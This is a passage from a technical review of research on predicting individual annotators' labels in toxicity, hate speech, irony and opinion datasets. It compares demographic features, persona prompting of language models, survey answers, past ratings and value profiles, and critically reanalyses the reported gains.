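K is the number of labels. The value of u is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it considers all labels equally likely. The gate is

α = σ((u − τ)/T)

where σ is the logistic function. The gate is half open when u equals τ, and T controls how gradually it opens. A small network computes the correction r from the text vector and the average of the annotator's attribute embeddings. The final logits are

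z = z_text + α·r

Since r depends on the text as well as the profile, this model is interactive, not additive.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, close to the values Cai and Zafarani used. If the text-only probability of "hateful" is 0.50, then u = 1 and α = σ(5) ≈ 0.99, so almost the whole correction is applied. If the probability is 0.95, then u ≈ 0.29 and α ≈ σ(−2.1) ≈ 0.11. Suppose also that the correction for a fairly lenient annotator lowers the logit for "hateful" by 0.8 relative to the other label.

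| Text-only probability | Uncertainty u | Gate α | Final probability | Final probability without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With these settings, the gate is still half open at a probability of 0.89, so it blocks the correction only when the classifier is very confident. Even without a gate, a correction of this size would not change the predicted label at a probability of 0.95.

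Cai and Zafarani first train the text-only classifier on both individual and soft labels, so that its probabilities reflect how divided the annotators were. They then freeze it and train only the correction, giving more weight to uncertain texts.

### Larger gains on known annotators

The model was tested on Measuring Hate Speech, without the "unclear" labels, and on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, reduced to two labels. The table shows AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. ToxDect-RoBERTa is an encoder already trained to detect toxic language.

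| Dataset and encoder | Text only | Special tokens | Gated model | Gain over text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech, ToxDect-RoBERTa | 86.86 | 86.75 | 87.02 | 0.16 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 | 87.39 | 0.32 |
| POPQUORN, ToxDect-RoBERTa | 71.68 | 71.46 | 73.73 | 2.05 |
| POPQUORN, BERTweet | 71.55 | 73.94 | 75.71 | 4.16 |

Cai and Zafarani list the third gain as 2.27 points, but that is the difference from the model with special tokens. The gain over the text-only model is 2.05 points.

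A gain of 0.32 points means the model correctly ranks about three more of every 1,000 pairs of a hateful and a non-hateful label, and a gain of 4.16 points means about 42 more.

With both encoders, the gain was about 13 times as large on POPQUORN as on Measuring Hate Speech. One important difference between the tests is that only the Measuring Hate Speech test used new annotators as well as new comments. Cai and Zafarani judged that holding out both for POPQUORN would leave too few labels, so everyone in its test set had also supplied training labels, about 35 each on average.

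Much of the larger gain may therefore come from recognising individual annotators, as it did when Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model on the same offensiveness ratings. Cai and Zafarani point instead to POPQUORN's small training set of 1,050 comments and its many disputed texts, both of which make labels harder to predict from text alone. Both explanations may be partly right, and a test on new POPQUORN annotators would help show how much each contributes.

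They also ran a shuffled control on pairs of annotators who had given the same comment opposite labels. The model got a pair right if it assigned a higher probability of "hateful" (or "offensive") to the annotator who had chosen that label. It consistently did better with true profiles than with shuffled ones.

Passing this test is good evidence of real group differences if the annotators are new to the model. If they also appear in the training data, the model could pass by recognizing individuals from their profiles, unless the shuffle gives each person one false profile and keeps it throughout.

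The gains were largest on texts where annotators disagreed strongly or the text-only prediction was uncertain. On texts without disagreement, the correction could make predictions worse, because any difference the model predicts between annotators of such a text is an error. Most test comments in Measuring Hate Speech show no disagreement, partly because they have so few labels. This lack of disagreement may help explain the small overall gain.

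The gate seems to contribute little. When Cai and Zafarani removed it from the BERTweet model, the AUC on Measuring Hate Speech rose slightly, from 87.39 to 87.50, while macro F1 fell from 77.3 to 76.9. They conclude that the main benefit comes from adding demographics as a separate correction. But fine-tuning a small language model with a written description of the annotator is simpler and did at least as well on this dataset, reaching an AUC of 87.54, up from 87.05 with text alone.

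### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

All the models above learned from annotators' labels. Sociodemographic prompting skips this training and instead asks a language model how a person with a given demographic profile would label a text.

Cai and Zafarani added demographics to the prompts of three language models on the same two datasets. This lowered the AUC in five of six cases, by 0.8 to 8.1 points. The exception was Mistral 7B on Measuring Hate Speech, which gained 1.8 points.

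On POPQUORN, Mistral's accuracy rose from 45% to 75% when the prompt included demographics, but its AUC fell from 54.7 to 46.6, slightly worse than random ranking. About 76% of the test labels are "not offensive", so the model had probably started giving that answer almost every time.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared predicted and real rating distributions for 23 open-weight models. They tested 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 12 instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Profiles improved the predictions of ten base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

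Without profiles, the base models matched annotators less well than the instruction-tuned models did, so they had more room to improve. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but the benefit of adding a profile was almost unrelated to model size (correlation of 0.016). None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

Profiles often shifted ratings in the same direction, regardless of whom they described. Without profiles, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Adding profiles raised the ratings and so improved the match. But only five of the 11 profiles moved ratings in the direction that the group they described differed from other annotators.

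When an annotator's demographic profile raised instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings, those ratings tended to move away from the human ones. Agreement fell most for Black annotators, whose views the models caricatured by exaggerating them.

### Every combination of attributes

Most studies of demographic prompting compare a prompt without demographics to one with either a single attribute or the full profile. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of attributes on five tasks with five to nine attributes each, 955 combinations in total. They tested these on five language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using three wordings of the prompt.

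They measured agreement with annotators by quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that has a maximum of 1 and penalizes large errors on the rating scale more than near misses. In the table, "single attributes" is the average over prompts with one attribute, calculated from their results.

| Task and model | No demographics | Single attributes | Best combination | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
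| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.323 (LGBTQ+ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| Toxicity, Qwen | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ+ status, religion) | 0.240 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek | 0.100 | 0.064 | none above baseline | 0.072 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.357 (education, Hispanic or not) | 0.267 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.388 | 0.345 | none above baseline | 0.305 |
| Politeness, Gemma | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.411 (occupation) | 0.393 |
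| Politeness, Llama | 0.349 | 0.258 | none above baseline | 0.239 |
| Offensiveness, Qwen | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.256 (race) | 0.205 |
| Offensiveness, Gemma | 0.248 | 0.170 | none above baseline | 0.175 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and falls with the full set. This holds for most cases where demographics helped at all. Exceptions include DeepSeek on sentiment, which did best with five attributes (0.291, compared with 0.265 without demographics). The full set was never best, but it sometimes did better than no demographics, as with Qwen on toxicity.

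However, comparing the best combination of three attributes with the full set of eight is somewhat unfair. There are 56 combinations of three but only one of all eight, and the best of 56 scores will usually be higher than a single score, even if the number of attributes has no effect. Choosing the best combination on some texts and testing it on others would remove this advantage.

The averages in the table are a fairer comparison. For all five models, the full set of attributes did better than the average single attribute on toxicity and worse on sentiment. The claim that more attributes hurt is therefore well supported for sentiment, but on toxicity it depends on knowing in advance which few attributes to choose.

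The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the gains and losses. Adding demographics changes the model's task from rating the text to predicting how a person with those attributes would rate it. Llama's agreement on politeness fell by 0.07 to 0.11 whichever attribute the prompt named, which suggests that the change of task caused part of the drop.

Something similar may have happened on the fifth task, emotion, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 48% to 61% when the prompt gave the person's age. It also rose by 7.9 to 12.4 percentage points with each of the other six attributes, including the father's occupation. The texts in this dataset describe their writers' own experiences, and each label is the emotion the writer reported, so the gain has little to do with how different readers judge a text. Testing a prompt that asks how "a person" would answer, without describing them, would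 show how much the wording matters.

### When groups respond to the same words

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tried to predict which attributes would help. The strength of an attribute's relationship to the human labels did not predict its effect in a prompt. They then measured how well each attribute helped predict labels in their classifier with a separate weight for every pair of word and demographic category. This measure did little better, as only one of its 25 correlations with the prompting results was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

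They argue that it also matters whether groups respond to the same words. For each attribute, they calculated the rank correlation between each pair of groups' weights for the 200 most influential words. On toxicity, the average correlation was 0.25 for race and 0.21 for LGBTQ+ status, and both attributes appear in many of the best prompts. On sentiment, the correlation between women's and men's weights was −0.63, and they think a prompt cannot reconcile such opposing patterns.

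This explanation is not fully convincing, because a prompt names only one gender at a time. The annotator's gender should be especially useful if women and men reacted to words in opposite ways, and would add nothing beyond the text if they reacted identically. The explanation works better if language models can predict how people in general respond to a word but not how groups differ.

The measure also exaggerates conflict, because the classifier's weight for a group on a given word is only an adjustment to that word's general weight. If "threat" has a general weight of 1.0, adjusted by +0.2 for women and −0.2 for men, the adjustments have opposite signs, but the word still counts towards toxicity for both groups, with total weights of 1.2 and 0.8.

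This may be why all seven comparisons in which an attribute has two main groups were negative. These include women versus men on every task and parents versus non-parents on toxicity. The positive figure for race is an average over 1,128 pairs among 48 categories, most of them very small, so it is weak evidence of how Black and White annotators compare.

The measure also fails to predict some results. On toxicity, the importance of religion had an average correlation of almost zero, yet it was the best attribute for Gemma. On emotion, the correlation was higher for country than for age, but adding country cut Gemma's accuracy from 73% to 47%. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their measures reliably shows which attributes a given model can use.

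### Why training changes the effect of extra attributes

A trained model can learn from labels which attributes matter and in which direction. Suppose being LGBTQ+ raises an annotator's toxicity ratings by 0.3 points on average, while being a parent has no effect. With enough data, a trained model will learn a positive effect for being LGBTQ+ and almost none for being a parent. A prompted model might raise its predicted rating for parents by 0.2 points because of a stereotype that they are easily offended, and it has no labels to learn otherwise from.

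Each extra attribute can lead a prompted model to make another such mistake, although the combined error is not simply the sum of the separate ones. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as a woman, the match with women's ratings fell by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

Trained and prompted models can be compared fairly directly on the toxicity data by Kumar and colleagues, because Zhang and Çöltekin trained a model on the same eight attributes that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used in prompts. Adding all eight raised the trained model's F1 by 0.03 to 0.04 with BERT or RoBERTa. Of the five prompted models, only Qwen improved clearly with the full set. Gemma's score hardly changed, and the other three got worse.

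Part of the trained model's advantage may come from recognising known annotators by their distinctive profiles. A prompted model has not been trained on those annotators' labels, so a distinctive profile gives it only a longer description. When Orlikowski and colleagues put their four attributes into prompts without any training, the effect was inconsistent, whereas training produced small gains for known annotators.

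Researchers can also use human data to improve prompts without training, by choosing which attributes to include. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked six language models to predict answers to four social surveys from Germany and the United States. Each prompt described a real participant by five of their other survey answers, which could include attitudes as well as demographics. The models did better when the researchers chose the five attributes by their correlation with the target question in the survey data than when a language model chose them.

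As in Cai and Zafarani's experiment, the results depended on how much people disagreed. Prompts with personal descriptions worked better on questions that divided the participants than on those where most agreed, and the reverse was true of prompts without descriptions.

However, Fröhling and colleagues compared only the overall distribution of answers. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will score badly on a divisive question, and varied descriptions can help just by making its answers more varied. Swapping any two participants' predicted answers would not change the score, so the result does not show that the model could predict who would give which answer.

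## Demographics compared with survey answers, past ratings and values

Age, gender and ethnicity are indirect clues to how someone will label a text. Developers could instead ask annotators what they think of toxic comments, or look at how they labelled earlier texts. Once a model uses that information, adding demographics may do little to improve its predictions.

### Survey answers and the view of the targeted group

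In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) try to predict whether a text offends the people it targets, who are often a small minority of the annotators. A fine-tuned GPT-2 first lists the groups that the text targets. The system then looks for annotators whose profiles match those groups, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa predicts how each of them would rate the text.

On the toxicity data by Kumar and colleagues, the system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a text-only baseline. The first step, identifying the targeted groups, is the weaker one. GPT-2 identified exactly the right groups for 58 of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand.

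RoBERTa's input contains two descriptions of the annotator, followed by the comment. One gives the annotator's demographics, including their politics and how important religion is to them. The other summarises their answers to a short survey about which kinds of site they use, whether they have seen or received toxic comments, and whether they think technology improves people's lives and toxic comments are a problem. The table shows the mean absolute error on individual ratings.

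| Added to the text | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| IDs | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and IDs | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and IDs | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographics and survey answers help equally on their own, and the two together help more than either does alone.

The text-only model learned from each comment's average rating, not from individual ratings. This matters less than usual because all the models minimise squared error. The single prediction with the smallest squared error over five ratings is their average, so both kinds of training favour the same prediction. However, the other models had five training examples per comment instead of one.

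### Why IDs made the predictions worse

The researchers explain this by suggesting that a language model can use words well but not arbitrary codes. A comparison with jury learning on the same dataset supports this explanation. Gordon and colleagues gave each annotator a separate vector, and adding it to the demographics cut their model's error from 0.81 to 0.61. When Fleisig and colleagues added annotator IDs as text to a similar set of demographics, their model's error rose from 0.77 to 0.80.

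RoBERTa probably splits a long ID into pieces that also occur in other people's IDs, so it has to learn which combination of pieces belongs to which person. It had only about 18 training labels per person. IDs written as text helped the model by Orlikowski and colleagues, but that model was far larger and had about 56 labels per person.

The dataset in this experiment had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. The written answers therefore identify most annotators as precisely as the IDs do, and the answers are easier for RoBERTa to use.

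The researchers held out only about one comment in 20 for testing, so nearly all the test annotators had also labelled training comments. Some of the drop from 0.88 to 0.69 may therefore come from the model identifying individual annotators by their survey answers.

Fleisig and colleagues also trained models on the text plus a single annotator feature. The annotator's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem gave the lowest error (0.87), followed by race (0.88). This ranking is uncertain because nine of the 11 features gave a larger error than the text alone. Adding an irrelevant attribute should not raise the error from 0.88 to 1.0, so some of these models probably trained badly.

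Three features together (race, opinion on toxic comments and social media use) gave 0.79, the same as the full set of demographics. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen questions could replace more intrusive ones, such as those about sexual orientation.

### Guessed demographics in place of real ones

In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi and colleagues used the same dataset and added each person's rating history, meaning their ratings of other comments. They tested four models. Two are language models that receive all the information in a prompt, and the other two pass it through a text encoder to a small trained network. The table shows the errors of one prompted model and of the better of the two trained networks.

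| Added to the text | Mistral (prompted) | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Rating history | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and history | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| History and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| History, survey answers and guessed demographics | 0.70 | 0.66 |
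| History, survey answers and true demographics | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Demographics were the least useful of the three kinds of information in all four models. In Jaggi and colleagues' results, adding demographics to rating history raised the error of every model by 0.02 to 0.03 points, although they write that demographics improved on rating history.

The prompted models cannot have learned to identify individual annotators during training, so their gains are better evidence about predicting new people's ratings. But past ratings also contain information about how people use the scale in general, so some of the gain may not depend on whose ratings the model is given. Giving it a different person's ratings would be a good control.

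The researchers trained a separate model to guess each annotator's demographics from their survey answers and rating history. They report that the guessed demographics worked about as well as the true ones. But for three of the four models, true demographics lowered the error by only 0.01 once the model had survey answers and history, and guessed ones did not lower it at all.

The best trained model is the exception, because guessed demographics helped it clearly less than true ones, cutting its error by 0.03 rather than 0.08. It may have used the true profiles to identify individual annotators. Its results are also erratic, since adding survey answers to past ratings made its predictions worse.

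If guessed attributes work as well as real ones, the real ones add no information about the person beyond what the survey answers and past ratings already contain. This could be because the attributes can be inferred from the answers so well that asking for them is unnecessary, or because the attributes have little to do with the ratings.

The accuracy of the guesses supports the second reason. They were right about gender 63% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common answer. For LGBTQ+ status, they were right 38% of the time, compared with 81%. (For race, the paper gives 47% against 9%, but the most common race in a US pool almost certainly makes up more than 9% of it.) Attributes that are wrong this often work somewhat like a shuffled control, and for three of the models the true values were barely better.

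### The same information about new annotators

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on people the model had never seen. It also tested a new input called a value profile, a written list of beliefs that might explain how a person labels.

Gemini 1.5 Pro produces the profile by reading some of the person's past ratings and writing phrases such as "Profanity tolerance" or "Discomfort with stereotyping". A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicts the person's other ratings from the profile. The researchers trained Gemma on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half, repeating the split five times. They did not hold out texts, so the same texts could appear in both training and testing.

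The table shows accuracy in percent. The political questions come from a survey of US opinion.

| Information about the person | Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| All demographics | 70.7 | 71.6 | 61.0 |
| Value profile | 74.8 | 75.7 | 60.3 |
| Value profile and demographics | 75.0 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| 1 past rating | 71.6 | 72.9 | 53.9 |
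| 8 past ratings | 75.5 | 76.3 | 60.0 |
| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for DICES) | 76.3 | 77.0 | 62.3 |

In the toxicity column, "all demographics" covers 18 items, including the survey answers that Fleisig and colleagues used. Such information cut their model's error by 22% for known annotators. For new annotators, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and one past rating helped more than all 18 items combined. Much of the earlier gain therefore probably came from recognising individual annotators.

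But the two experiments differ in other ways. Sorensen and colleagues reduced the ratings to two labels and used only 864 annotators, half of them for training. A larger sample might show some benefit from the survey answers.

The researchers also measured how much each kind of information reduced the model's log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. On toxicity, past ratings reduced it by 0.079. Value profiles produced 76% of that reduction, and demographics produced 4%.

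Political opinions are the exception, with demographics achieving 81% of the reduction. Most of this came from ideology, which predicts political opinions well because it is itself a summary of them. Ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, while the attributes that the researchers class as identity rather than values raised it only to 53.3%.

How well value profiles work depends on the model that writes them. When Gemma 2 27B wrote them for DICES, accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than with no information about the annotator. The study also did not test a simpler alternative, giving the model only the share of past texts that the person had called toxic. If that number worked as well, the profiles would mostly describe how strict people are.

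### Past ratings in a competition system

The winning system in LeWiDi-2025 also relied on past ratings. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) fine-tuned a language model to take as input an annotator's demographics, then as many of that person's earlier ratings as would fit, and then the new text. For irony, about 16 earlier ratings fit on average.

The full system got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong. The error rate was 29.5% without demographics and 30.5% with only one past rating. On the sarcasm dataset, removing demographics made no difference, while cutting the past ratings to one raised the average error from 0.156 to 0.185. The competition used an instance split, which made this an easy test for demographic features.

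*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) compares types of self-disclosure by Reddit users as predictors of their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographics were the most useful type, but five similar past comments by the same person predicted the verdict better. Using many or all of a person's posts gave worse results than using these five.

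### Grouping people by how they label

Developers can group annotators by their past ratings instead of by demographics. Sorensen and colleagues chose a few value profiles and assigned each annotator to the one that best predicted their past ratings. On DICES, two such groups raised accuracy to 75.6%, almost as high as with a separate profile for each person. Grouping by country, the most useful demographic attribute, gave 71.6%.

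One of the two profiles describes high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to hostility. When the researchers used four groups, each contained nearly the same mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and countries. These annotators therefore seem to differ mainly in strictness, which their demographics do not reveal.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators by agreement alone. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts both labelled and use 1 minus kappa as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm then forms a few groups, usually three. Each group's majority label becomes a training target, and the final prediction is a vote across the groups.

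The study covers 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, 15 of which had enough annotators to form groups. One model design has a shared encoder and an output layer for each annotator or group. On the 15 datasets, it averaged a macro F1 of 64 with groups and 57 with individual annotators. A model trained on majority labels scored 53.

Three of the majority-label models had probably learned nothing. Their scores on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment (23.5), Mozambican Portuguese sentiment (26.5) and English hate speech (47.4) are almost exactly what a program would get by always giving the most common label. Without these three datasets, the gain over majority labels is still useful, with averages of 64 for groups, 61 for individuals and 58 for majority labels.

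These results provide little evidence about demographics, because the datasets contain only anonymous IDs. Belay and colleagues also scored the models on majority labels, so the gain does not show that the models predict individuals' labels better. The gain probably arises because groups have more training data than individual annotators. One Nigerian Pidgin annotator supplied only 676 labels, too few to train an output layer well.

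The method also needs annotators who have labelled the same texts. In EXIST, each person shares tweets with only five others, so the method could not compare people from different batches. Value profiles avoid this problem because the model can compare how people responded to different texts.

### Which attitudes matter

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language to see which characteristics of annotators and texts are associated with higher ratings. Its regressions include a term for each annotator and each text, and shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero. An effect "survives" if its 90% interval still excludes zero.

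In POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator attribute had an effect on its own. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the differences Pei and Jurgens found in POPQUORN may have disappeared because the model includes a term for each annotator.

A few combinations of features did hold up. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so the differences partly cancel out in a model that uses only age. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones, an effect that an additive model could not represent.

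The third dataset, D3CODE, has annotators from several countries. Maurer and colleagues randomly split them into two equal groups and analysed each group separately. Only one characteristic passed their strict test on its own in both groups, a moral-values score measuring how much a person cares about protecting others from harm. About half of the effects that passed did so in only one group, so even these effects may not carry over to new people.

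In the toxicity data by Kumar and colleagues, the factors whose effects held across all three samples were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers are of little use as inputs because annotators give them separately for each comment, so a developer who asked for them could just as well ask for the rating.

General attitudes are more practical. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) collected new labels for two datasets from annotators who also completed established psychological questionnaires. Annotators with stronger right-wing authoritarian attitudes labelled more texts as sexist, while those who favoured social hierarchies or held neosexist views, such as resentment of measures for gender equality, labelled fewer.

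Authoritarian attitudes and support for hierarchy both tend to go with conservative politics, so a single attribute for "conservative" could mix two opposite effects. However, although some information about the annotators could improve the classifiers, too much made them worse.

*Whose Values?* (2025) reports a related pattern in a task where people judged which of 19 values a post expresses. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were either more likely or less likely to see it in a post, even after the researchers accounted for age and party. Orlikowski and colleagues cite similar evidence from Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found attitudes towards the task more informative than demographics.

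### What the alternatives cost

Past ratings predict best, but a new user has none, so a platform would have to ask each person to label some texts before it could predict their reactions. On toxicity, eight ratings raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and up to 32 raised it by 5.8. If a label takes 15 seconds, eight would take two minutes per person, or about 33,000 hours for a million users.

Choosing the texts well could reduce this. According to Zhang and Çöltekin, Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that a small number of labels on highly controversial texts was enough to clearly outperform a general model. But users would first have to read some of the most upsetting material.

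Long rating histories also take more time to process than a demographic profile, which adds only a line to the prompt. Sorensen and Choi's system needed 23.5 hours on one high-end processor to make 18,693 irony predictions, or about 4.5 seconds each. They say they did not optimise it well and that storing the repeated part of each prompt could make it faster.

Survey answers take less work to collect, since people give them once and a model can use them for every text. But the most informative questions can be as sensitive as those about demographics. In the toxicity data, the most useful single item for new annotators was the importance of religion, and for political opinions it was ideology. Questions about sexist or authoritarian attitudes are more intrusive, and people may not answer them honestly. Even harmless-looking answers can help a model infer someone's demographics, which also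 raises privacy problems.

Past ratings can be just as revealing. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by their answers to political questions, one group was almost entirely self-described conservatives, although the model had no information about anyone's ideology.

Value profiles at least put such inferences into words that the person can read and correct. They are still guesses, because different values can lead to the same ratings. Someone who rarely calls comments toxic might believe strongly in free speech or be used to insults. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles instead, which would let them choose what to reveal but require more work from each new user.

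## What ethnicity and nationality stand for in the data

Nationality and ethnicity have produced some of the best reported results in predicting who finds a text ironic. But a person's nationality is closely linked to the language they read, where they live and which texts a project gives them to label. A model that improves when it receives nationality may be using it as a proxy for any of these.

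### An irony model with one attribute at a time

*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came fourth in that competition. The system turns each attribute into an embedding of eight numbers, joins the embeddings to a text vector from the encoder RoBERTa-Large, normalises the result and passes it to a linear layer. Apart from the normalisation, the model is additive, so it cannot learn an effect of being Irish that is specific to a particular joke.

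The team also trained versions with a single attribute and concluded that nationality and ethnicity produced the largest gains. The table shows the results on MultiPICo, the irony dataset in nine languages. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Input | Distance from soft labels | Error on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 0.518 | 0.316 |
| Text only | 0.450 | 0.318 |
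| Text and five attributes (submitted model) | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| Text and nationality | 0.435 | 0.307 |
| Text and ethnicity | 0.435 | 0.311 |
| Text and country of birth | 0.442 | 0.309 |
| Text and gender | 0.444 | 0.310 |
| Text and employment status | 0.442 | 0.313 |
| Text and age | 0.443 | 0.314 |
| Text and student status | 0.449 | 0.315 |
| Text and country of residence | 0.470 | 0.329 |

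With nationality added to the text, the model got about 11 more labels right per 1,000 than with the text alone. Gender did almost as well, with about 3 fewer correct labels per 1,000 than nationality, or about 56 of the roughly 18,700 test labels. On individual labels, ethnicity did slightly worse than gender.

These differences are probably too small to rank the attributes. The paper gives one score per model and doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. Country of residence raised the error by 0.011, the same amount by which nationality lowered it, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

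The team also seems to have compared the attributes on the test data. The submitted model's scores in the table match its official test scores, and Leonardelli and colleagues list the single-attribute runs among the experiments teams ran after submitting. Nationality is therefore the best of eight attributes on the same texts used to measure its gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. In the official ranking, the submitted model's error of 0.311 was statistically tied with that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

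The text-only baseline is another problem. The paper calls it "RoBERTa Base", which is also the name of an encoder with about a third as many weights as RoBERTa-Large. If the baseline used that smaller encoder, part of every gain in the table comes from the larger one. That would help explain why seven different attributes all improved the scores.

In preliminary experiments, combining nationality, country of birth, country of residence and ethnicity lowered performance. Sanghani and colleagues suggest that the four attributes are redundant and noisy. Together, the attributes have 110 possible values, and 18 of the 48 countries of birth have only one annotator each. The submitted model therefore left out nationality and country of birth but kept country of residence, which later proved to be the worst attribute when used alone.

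### Three Chinese annotators and one German

The competition's paraphrase dataset is a clearer case of nationality standing in for an annotator's identity. Four people rated how similar the two questions were in each of 500 pairs, on a scale from −5 to 5. Three of them are Chinese and one is German, so "German" identifies a single person.

One pair consists of the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" Its four ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The published example does not list the annotators' nationalities, but suppose the only German gave the 5. A model that predicts the same rating for everyone will be off by at least 3.25 points on average. If the model also receives nationality, it can predict 5 for the German and −1 for the other three, which reduces the average error to 1.75 points. However, this would not help it predict how a second German would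 rate the pair.

| Input | Distance from soft labels | Error on individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.640 | 0.380 |
| Text and four attributes (submitted model) | 1.610 | 0.200 |
| Text and nationality | 1.063 | 0.270 |
| Text and education | 1.114 | 0.250 |
| Text and age | 1.118 | 0.190 |
| Text and gender | 1.145 | 0.188 |

An individual error of 0.200 means predictions were off by two points on average, and 0.270 means 2.7 points. Nationality alone gave the best soft labels but worse individual labels than the full set. This can happen because soft labels don't record who gave which rating.

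However, the education result suggests that the attributes had little to do with these scores. All four annotators are master's students, so education cannot distinguish between them. Some other difference between the models must explain why the one with education had an individual error of 0.250, compared with 0.380 for the text-only model.

The system's design supports the same conclusion. For this dataset, it predicts all four annotators' ratings at once, with a separate output for each. The same four people rated every pair, so their profiles are the same for every text and add no information. The single-attribute models also have similar soft-label distances, between 1.06 and 1.15, while the submitted model's is 1.61. The team may have changed the training set-up between the submission and the later runs.

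### Language, migration and recruitment

MultiPICo has far more annotators, 506 from 33 countries, but their nationality is closely tied to language. Twelve nationalities have between 24 and 27 annotators each, which looks like the result of recruiting a set number of people for each language or regional variety. An annotator's nationality therefore often indicates which language the post is in.

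This could matter a good deal for RoBERTa-Large, which was trained mainly on English text. If annotators label Hindi posts as ironic more often than Dutch ones, an encoder that handles neither language well can use "Indian" and "Dutch" to predict the difference. Leonardelli and colleagues report that most other teams used multilingual encoders. These can identify the language from the post itself, so nationality may help them less.

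Sanghani and colleagues also plot the nationality embeddings and find some regional clusters. These could reflect shared culture, but they would also appear if the model had learned only about languages. Austrians and Germans, for example, would get similar embeddings if both groups labelled the same German posts.

Country of residence is a worse guide to language because many annotators live abroad. The dataset includes 39 Indian nationals, but nobody who lives in India. At least 163 annotators, almost a third, come from countries where no annotator lives, including Colombia, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Of the 54 annotators who live in the United Kingdom, only 18 are British. So country of residence groups people who probably labelled posts in several languages, which may be why it didn't help predict labels.

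As a result, "Indian" in this dataset means Indians who live abroad and do paid online tasks. They may well read irony differently from people in Delhi or Chennai, but a model trained on their labels cannot learn whether they do.

Recruitment rules also vary between projects, and sometimes within one. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) required its Japanese annotators to live in Japan and Chinese annotators to live in China, but its English annotators only had to be native speakers. A difference between the Japanese and English groups could therefore come from residence as well as language.

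*CulturALL* (2026) lists six Chinese annotators. Two labelled data in Chinese, and the other four labelled data in Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese, which they had studied for eight to 20 years. A model given only their nationality would treat native speakers and advanced learners as the same kind of reader.

Stricter nationality rules don't make national groups comparable in other ways. *JuICE* (2026) accepted only people who had spent at least half their life in the country they represented. But nine of its ten Korean annotators are women and 13 of its 14 Bangladeshi annotators are men, so comparing the two countries would be almost the same as comparing women with men.

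In the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 69% of Indian annotators are men, compared with 50% of French annotators. Organisers can reduce such imbalances by selecting a subset of annotators. In a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the shares are 54% and 49%.

### When groups label different texts

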